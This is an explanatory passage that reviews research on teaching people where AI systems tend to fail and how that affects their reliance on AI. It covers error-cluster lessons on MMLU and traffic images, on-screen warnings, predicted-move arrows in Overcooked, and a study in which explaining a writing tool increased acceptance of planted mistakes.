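1. *Collect the errors.* People do the task with and without the AI, which shows where each goes wrong and when people already rely on the AI.
2. *Group them.* A program turns each case into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar cases. It then looks for groups of neighboring cases where people should rely on the AI more, or less, than they do.
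3. *Describe each group.* A language model sees 15 cases from inside the group and five from outside, and writes a description that separates them.
4. *Show examples.* The learner tries a case with the AI's answer on screen and finds out who was right. The learner then reads the description, looks through more cases from the group, and later repeats any lesson they got wrong.
5. *Test the learner.* The learner works through new cases with the AI, without feedback.

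In the second step, the value of teaching a rule about group N is

G = Σ (loss from the person's usual choice − loss from following the rule),

added up over the cases in N. Suppose people usually accept the AI's answer on 50 night scenes and get 30 wrong, but would get only 20 wrong by ignoring it. Teaching them to ignore it there gains ten correct answers. A failure that people already catch gains nothing, however often it occurs.

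The third step usually takes several attempts. One group consisted of night scenes on highways without cars. The first description mentioned the highway and the night but not the empty road, because the image captions listed only things that were present. The program then found a city street at night with many cars, which matched the description even though it was outside the group, and a highway scene inside the group that matched poorly. After two revisions with such counterexamples, the description specified an uncongested highway.

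### A description people can use

One description from this project concerns GPT-3.5 and covers "questions related to global statistics and trends", such as military spending. GPT-3.5 got only 42% of the questions on global facts right in MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. As advice, the description becomes "don't rely on the AI for global statistics". People can recognize such a question before they see the AI's answer, and they need to remember only one condition. Outside a test, they can look the figure up. By contrast, a description from a task about spotting traffic lights covers city streets and highways with varying weather, traffic and signs. This fits almost any photo of a road, so it gives people no reason to treat one photo differently from another.

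Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures of whether a group of cases is worth teaching:

coverage = (errors in the group) / (all errors)

error ratio = (errors in the group) / (correct answers in the group)

If an AI gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and 12 of those errors are among 20 questions about global statistics, that group of questions has a coverage of 40% and an error ratio of 12 wrong answers to 8 correct ones, or 1.5. A broader group such as "complex problems" might cover nearly all the errors but include so many correct answers that a warning about it is useless.

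Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, add that a description should tell people what to do. They tested short on-screen warnings with 225 people across three tasks. In one task, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. When a review had more than three exclamation marks, the warning said that the AI was right only 20% of the time on such reviews. With only two possible answers, anyone who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer on these reviews would have been right 80% of the time. But people who saw the warning did not do significantly better on them than people who didn't. Telling people to choose the opposite answer would probably have helped more.

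A warning that the AI often confused two kinds of woodpecker worked better. People could also infer from it what the right answer probably was. Those who saw the warning identified these birds significantly better than those who saw only the AI's answers. However, people working without any AI also did better than those who saw only its answers, so the warning mainly undid harm that the AI had caused.

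In the third task, labeling satellite photos, people with the warnings started well ahead of people working without an AI, but the two groups were about equal after 30 photos. This suggests the warnings gave people an early advantage that the other group later made up through practice, although that group was learning to label photos rather than where an AI fails.

### Where the early lessons broke down

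Mozannar and colleagues had mixed results. In the traffic-light task, people who took the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% of people who used the AI without lessons (p = 0.042). But people who had practice and feedback without the descriptions reached 80.4%, and the 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of training could easily be chance. Since several descriptions fitted almost any road, practice may explain much of the improvement.

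On MMLU questions, the lessons made no difference. People using the AI scored 74.4% after the lessons and 75.0% without them. One likely reason is that the lessons added little to what everyone, including the untaught group, had already read on a card listing the AI's accuracy by subject, such as 42% for global facts and 85% for marketing.

To look for other explanations, Stringham and colleagues first checked whether the AI's errors had patterns worth teaching, using the subject labels that came with the questions. They counted a subject as a pattern if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the AI was wrong at least a third of the time. All five MMLU math subjects and two of the health subjects qualified for GPT-3.5, so a lack of patterns was not the problem.

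They then tested whether automated methods could find the patterns they already knew. A language model rated how well the generated descriptions matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The 2023 method never averaged above 3.25, and descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. In most comparisons, simply showing GPT-4o the questions the AI had got wrong and asking what they had in common worked better. On MMLU math, this approach scored 4.47, compared with 2.40 for the 2023 method. For abstract algebra, its description named eigenvectors and cyclic groups, while the description from the 2023 method referred to complex problem-solving and logical reasoning.

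Stringham and colleagues conclude that finding and describing the failures is the main weak point. This can't fully explain the flat MMLU scores, because their own user study used the same 2023 descriptions and found that teaching worked. The studies differed mainly in what they measured.

### Testing the forecast instead of the team

A team's accuracy depends on how well the person does without the AI, as well as on what they know about it. Suppose a person has learned that an AI gets 42% of questions about global statistics right, and that person would get only 40% right alone. Refusing the AI's help would slightly lower their score, even though their mental model of the AI is accurate. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people only whether they would use the AI for a question, which is close to failure forecasting.

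Twenty people went through the same 20 MMLU questions before and after the lessons. For each question, they said they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 improved (p = 0.0009), and the effect was large, at 0.88 standard deviations. The table shows how often people gave the right response for some MMLU subjects.

| Subject | Before lessons | After lessons |
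|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary math | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |
| Questions no lesson covered | 0% | 63% |

Stringham and colleagues added the five questions in the last row, which matched none of the lessons. People were right if they recognized this, but before the lessons they had nothing to compare the questions with. A rise from 0% to 63% on five of 20 questions adds about 16 points to the overall score. The average gain was 11 points for people with graduate training in computer science and 20 for the others, so these five questions may account for most of the gain. The study is therefore better evidence that people learned what the lessons covered than that they became much better at forecasting failures.

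The fall in scores on machine-learning questions may be partly an effect of the scoring. People had learned that the AI was bad at math and began to avoid it for machine-learning questions too. That was reasonable, because the AI got only 43% of those questions right in the 2023 data. But this test had only a few of them, and people lost points for avoiding the AI because it happened to get most of them right.

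The study also had no untaught group for comparison, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the same questions twice. Stringham and colleagues recruited participants through their own network after a pilot with online workers went badly. Even after the lessons, some participants gave the right response to only a quarter of the questions.

### Drawing the agent's next moves

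In a fast game, a player has little time to match the situation to a remembered description. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead showed players an Overcooked agent's predicted moves during play. They left the agent unchanged and trained a separate program on recordings of it. The program drew the agent's next three actions on the kitchen floor, mostly as arrows.

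The 87 participants saw these predictions, random predictions or none. Each played two 80-second games in each of five kitchens, one with a self-play agent and one with a more cooperative agent. The game ran at five steps per second to give people more time to respond.

The trained predictor significantly raised scores in four of the five kitchens, with both agents. Random arrows didn't help. In the remaining kitchen, most teams had one player fill the pots and the other serve, so their paths rarely crossed and the arrows had little to prevent.

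People who saw the trained predictor's arrows also felt better able to predict their partner than people in either of the other groups. They were no more satisfied with the agent, which makes sense because the agent was the same in every group. Between 60% and 87% of the displayed actions were correct, depending on the kitchen and the agent.

The arrows may have worked without teaching people anything lasting. A player who sees an arrow pointing at their square can step aside without learning why the agent goes that way, and might pay less attention to its habits. Wang and colleagues did not test people after removing the display, and they relied on ratings to measure how well people could predict the agent. Still, arrows can prevent a collision the first time a player meets a habit, before experience can help.

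### Knowing how it works and missing its errors

Explaining how a system works is different from teaching people its failures. The explanations in the tank experiment improved people's descriptions of the agent but did not improve their predictions overall. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, found that knowing how a system works may even be associated with more mistakes.

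Researchers asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing tools to write a cover letter using a tool that suggested how to continue a sentence. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use it. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model generated the suggestions, how the tool filtered them, and how the user's text and instructions affected them. They had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

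| | How to use it | How it also works |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the tool answered correctly (out of 7) | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Accepted suggestions that contained a planted mistake | 15% | 23% |
| Accepted mistakes per 1,000 words of the letter | 6 | 11 |
| Ease of use (out of 5) | 3.9 | 4.4 |

People who had watched the longer video understood the tool better but accepted more mistakes per word (p = 0.015). Their finished letters also contained more errors (a difference of 0.67 standard deviations). Both groups were avoiding some mistakes, because someone who ignored mistakes would have accepted a faulty suggestion about 40% of the time.

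Rismani and colleagues suggest, as one possible interpretation, that the explanation made the tool seem more competent, so people trusted it too much. The group that saw the shorter video had a higher share of native English speakers (67% compared with 42%), and the difference in accepted mistakes per word was no longer significant after adjusting for this (p = 0.073). In a pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way, with faulty suggestions making up 22% of those accepted after the shorter video and 11% after the longer one.

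Even if the extra mistakes were due to chance, it makes sense that the longer video didn't help, because it explained how the tool produced suggestions but not where they went wrong. The tool also spoiled suggestions at random, so knowing how it worked couldn't have helped people predict which ones to distrust, and they had to read each one. The people in the storm-planning experiment who knew why their maps conflicted were in a similar position, and they also checked less than they needed to.

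### What people assume about everything else

Even a correct lesson can create false confidence if people apply it too broadly. People learned from the MMLU lessons that the AI did well on sociology. Stringham and colleagues suspect that they applied this to moral scenarios, where the AI was right only 44% of the time. Before the lessons, people expected it to fail on 16 of these questions, and afterward on only three. Telling people about an agent's strengths may be riskier than telling them about its weaknesses, because applying a strength too broadly leads them to accept wrong answers, while applying a weakness too broadly leads to some unnecessary work.

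People may also treat whatever the lessons leave out as safe. In a set of 4,900 school math problems, only one group of GPT-4o's errors met Stringham and colleagues' threshold, and it contained 11% of the model's mistakes. A user who perfectly learned a lesson about that group but trusted GPT-4o on everything else would still accept the other 89% of its mistakes.

People therefore benefit most from being told an agent's convention, its next move, or a kind of failure they can recognize and what to do about it. This spares them from having to learn through their own mistakes. Explaining how the system works is more likely to create false confidence, because it makes the system feel familiar without showing which answers to check. Lessons about failures carry less of that risk if people are also told what share of the errors the lessons leave out.
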